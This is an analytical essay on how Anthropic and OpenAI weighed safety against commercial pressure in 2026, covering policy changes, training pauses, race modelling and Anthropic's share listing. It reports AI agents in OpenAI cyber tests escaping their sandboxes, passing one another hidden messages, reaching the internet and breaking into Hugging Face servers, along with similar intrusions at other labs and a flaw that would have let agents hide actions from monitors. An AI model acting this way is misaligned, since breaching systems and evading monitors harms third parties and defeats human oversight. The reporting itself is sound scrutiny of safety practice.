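In February 2026, two months before it held back Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped a broader promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that contains its safety rules. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Under the new version, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

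The argument is partly right when rivals are close behind. But the old promise also covered harm that Anthropic's own model might do regardless of what other companies released, for example by breaking out of a test, and a rival's progress doesn't make that harm less likely. The exception also removes most of the cases in which the promise would have been expensive to keep. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within a month, so a rule like this would rarely have required either company to stop in 2026. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school noted that Anthropic delayed Mythos when its leaders "felt they were leading the pack".

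In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that reached the "critical" level of danger. In May 2026 it published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the second framework, which leaves out the promise to stop. The original promise still stands, but breaking it seems to carry no such penalty.

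In another dispute that February, Anthropic did refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. It had supplied the model to American defence and intelligence agencies since November 2024 through Palantir, a defence contractor. Talks over these limits broke down, and the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security".

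The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1 per cent of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. The designation threatened a larger loss, because companies that sell to the Pentagon might drop Claude too. If any did, growth elsewhere more than made up for it. Revenue in those six months was up 1,300 per cent on the year before, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

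So Anthropic was willing to turn down money and defy a powerful customer. But the refusal didn't delay any of its models or give a rival a technical lead, so it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution meant falling behind. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University also told NPR that the partnership with Palantir, which does targeting work for the Pentagon, fits poorly with the company's mission. The Pentagon had other suppliers, including OpenAI. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed its Pentagon contract.

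### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It had lowered their safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide their abilities. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. Each agent had its own sandbox, a computing environment that should have kept it away from the internet and the other agents.

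From 12 May, agents were nevertheless leaving one another messages on an internal server that stored software packages. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed this in late May and also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the agents and decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents crashed the server. OpenAI's repair wiped the messages, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

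Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, then told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, takes those dates from OpenAI's technical report.

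There is no evidence that anyone kept the tests running to make money. The tests were safety work, which OpenAI needed to judge how dangerous its models were. Staff who saw a few strange messages in May couldn't know what would happen in July, though OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner. It has also changed its rule so that staff should now pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

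Cost may have had more influence on what OpenAI chose to monitor. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't use it on these evaluations. It had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the wider monitoring it now requires takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. Tests that use $10 million of computing would therefore need another $2 million for monitoring. Customers wouldn't notice if a lab saved that money, just as families rarely notice how many staff a nursing home has at night. It isn't known whether OpenAI left out the monitoring to save money.

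Similar accidents happened at companies with quite different owners: two public benefit corporations, a company controlled by its founder, and part of an ordinary listed company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the accidents by the date they became public. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August Meta reported an intrusion by one of its models. On 18 September Google disclosed three that had happened in May, but only after a newspaper asked about them.

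### The pauses and what they cost

OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Stated cost | Products meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | The Hugging Face attack | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied; many Astra runs were still paused on 18 August | "Great cost and delays" to research | Existing models stayed on sale |
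| OpenAI, summer | The attack, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | No figure | GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September |
| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | No figure | GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models' intrusions into three organisations | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | No figure | Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September |
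| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | "A real competitive cost" | GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Its researchers' safety concerns | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | No figure | GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale |

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but didn't announce this until 23 October. During the pause it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. In an earlier pilot review, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research had separately found flaws, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions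 from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had not verified this.

Neither company has said how much it lost. A pause in training loses a company few sales at first, because customers keep using existing models. The loss comes later, if the next model is late and a rival wins the customers who would have bought it. By that measure, the summer pauses can't have hurt OpenAI very badly. According to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors in October that growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model whose training it had interrupted. Astra might have earned more if it had come out a few weeks earlier, but nobody outside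 OpenAI can say how much.

On one reading of the table, commercial owners tolerated expensive caution. OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models three times in about ten weeks while it was trying to raise money, and there is no public sign that Microsoft or any other investor resisted. The best evidence for this reading is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' concerns, before the model had harmed any customer. OpenAI also had some commercial reason to be careful, since a business that gives an agent access to its accounts doesn't want it to exceed its instructions.

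The other reading is that the pauses were short and mostly came after something had gone wrong. Hugging Face's loss came before every pause in the table. OpenAI had also promised to write safeguards for critically dangerous models into its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that by early September OpenAI had put Astra at the critical level for cyberattacks, restarted its largest training run and announced that a release was near, but still hadn't updated the framework. OpenAI did add protections, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the weights, but it was working them out as it went along, with a product almost ready to sell.

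Both readings fit the facts because they are about different questions. The pauses show that investors will accept delays of a few weeks, at least after a public embarrassment. None lasted long enough to show how investors would respond if a delay made the company lose its place among the leaders.

### Slowing down only together

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, looked for the same idea in Anthropic's October prospectus. He concluded that the company would let independent evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals did, but would do the rest only if the whole industry joined in. He also found that Anthropic's central business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed at this.

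A month later Anthropic slowed down alone after all. On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. In this it differed from the summer's pauses, though it followed months of alarming incidents across the industry. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted its staff's use of another.

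Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, according to WPXI, because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year. On his figures, six weeks is about 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which makes the delay look smaller. At that rate, the company could stop work for six weeks and still make as much progress in 12 months as it used to make in 21.

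Some of the work will also pay for itself. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The company has also built restricted clusters of computers to protect its weights and methods from thieves. A thief might do great harm with the weights, and a competitor who took the methods might hurt Anthropic by undercutting its prices. The work on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend, looks more like a pure cost.

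IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic will experiment on its own with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days, and wants regulators to be able to block training or deployment. He still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build the technology first.

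OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, calling for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each limit would rise only when companies can show that their safeguards are good enough. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had called for an international body with the power to slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

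The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next small piece of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this on 22 November and published the company's results. On a sample of OpenAI's code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then to 0.76, about the point at which models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems regularly. If these are natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gave the correct next piece rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for a model at 0.76.

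A company can measure perplexity before it sells or even finishes a model, so a limit based on it could cover internal models like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. But labs split text differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that the measure may miss gains from later stages of training. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that Pachocki also did not settle what a lab would have to achieve before passing the first limit, or who would check.

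Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race gives the companies' argument some support. In the model, two teams that don't know how capable they are, and consider each other's success as bad as a disaster, each take half of the possible precautions when the range of capability is 1. If one team instead takes every precaution while its rival still takes half, the careful team wins only when it is more capable by over half of the range, which happens one time in eight. The rival wins the other seven times, and half of its wins end in disaster.

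The rival might also notice and adjust. If it chooses safety level s, it wins with probability 1 − s²/2, and its AI works with probability s. Its best choice is s = 0.82, which maximises s × (1 − s²/2). It then wins two races in three, and 18 per cent of its wins end in disaster.

| What the two teams do | Risk of disaster | Careful team's chance of building a safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both take half of the precautions | 50% | 25% |
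| One takes every precaution, the other carries on as before | 44% | 12.5% |
| One takes every precaution, the other sees this and adjusts | 12% | 33% |
| Both take every precaution | 0% | 50% |

Acting together is best for both teams, as Amodei and OpenAI say. A team that is careful alone, with a rival that pays no attention, halves its own chance of success and makes the world only slightly safer. But if the rival sees the precautions and believes in them, it no longer has to cut so many corners to win, and even the team that went first ends up better off than in the race. (Armstrong and colleagues had the teams choose at the same moment, so letting one go first is an addition to their model.)

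In the model, then, a lab has a reason to slow down first, without waiting until everyone agrees, if rivals can check what it has done. Independent evaluators inside the company could make that possible. OpenAI complains that it can't tell whether other labs follow comparable standards, which means this condition isn't met. The result would be weaker with several rivals, since the others would still race among themselves if one team slowed down. It also depends on every team fearing a disaster, because a rival that thinks the danger is negligible has no reason to slow down.

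Rules that bind everyone would also benefit the companies asking for them. Under a limit on the most capable models, today's leaders could keep selling their products, and others could not overtake them. A company with billions in revenue can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small lab can, and some safeguards are almost impossible for developers who publish their weights. Slower progress would give companies longer to earn money from each model before a better one replaced it. A company that calls for joint restraint gives up very little until rivals or governments agree to it.

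But the proposals have drawbacks for the companies too. Amodei is asking for a regulator that could block his own next model. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress by publishing its perplexity figures, as Pachocki admits in a quote in Hindustan Times. There is also a legal reason to involve governments, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

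### Anthropic sells its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and its founders had sold another 23 million of their own. The sales totaled $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. A private sale to companies including Google and Nvidia raised another $26 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day.

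The money gives Anthropic more room to be careful, since it won't have to go back to investors soon. By Mowshowitz's count it already had $131 billion on hand, and the new money brings that to about $236 billion. But the company has promised to spend some $900 billion on computing power and data centres, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The cash covers about a quarter of that, and most of the rest will have to come from customers. A long delay that sent customers to a rival would therefore be dangerous even if every shareholder approved of it.

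Anthropic told different audiences different things about putting safety before profit. At the opening ceremony Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. That promise is much stronger than the February policy, which has an exception for close rivals, but it isn't binding. In the prospectus Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" and that its safeguards might prove inadequate. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought it still played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which a company selling shares has an obvious reason to do.

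Some campaigners think the listing settles the matter. On the first day of trading, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and near the Nasdaq in New York. An open letter that week condemned the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good".

Employees may turn out to exert more pressure than outside shareholders, who can't elect the directors on their own. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average. NPR reports that all seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, could dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model's release by a couple of months. OpenAI employees with far less at stake defeated the board in 2023.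 But people who are already rich can afford to lose some money for a principle, and many of Anthropic's staff joined because the company is concerned with safety.

The first test came 11 days after the listing, when Amodei announced the six-week delay. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, to $106.45. That added about $195 billion, based on the company's value at the end of its first day of trading. Investors may have liked the tighter security, cared more about other news, or thought six weeks too short to matter. But that day's trading does not support the expectation that shareholders would punish any delay at all.

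OpenAI may face the same test later. It filed preliminary papers for its own share sale in June, shortly after Anthropic did, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed the plan. Brockman thinks it could be ready by 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI has been trying to raise money privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation. The Wall Street Journal judged that Anthropic's success increased the pressure on OpenAI to list quickly. A company preparing to sell shares wants a new model and rising revenue to show investors, so holding back a model could be harder in the months before the sale than in the months after it.
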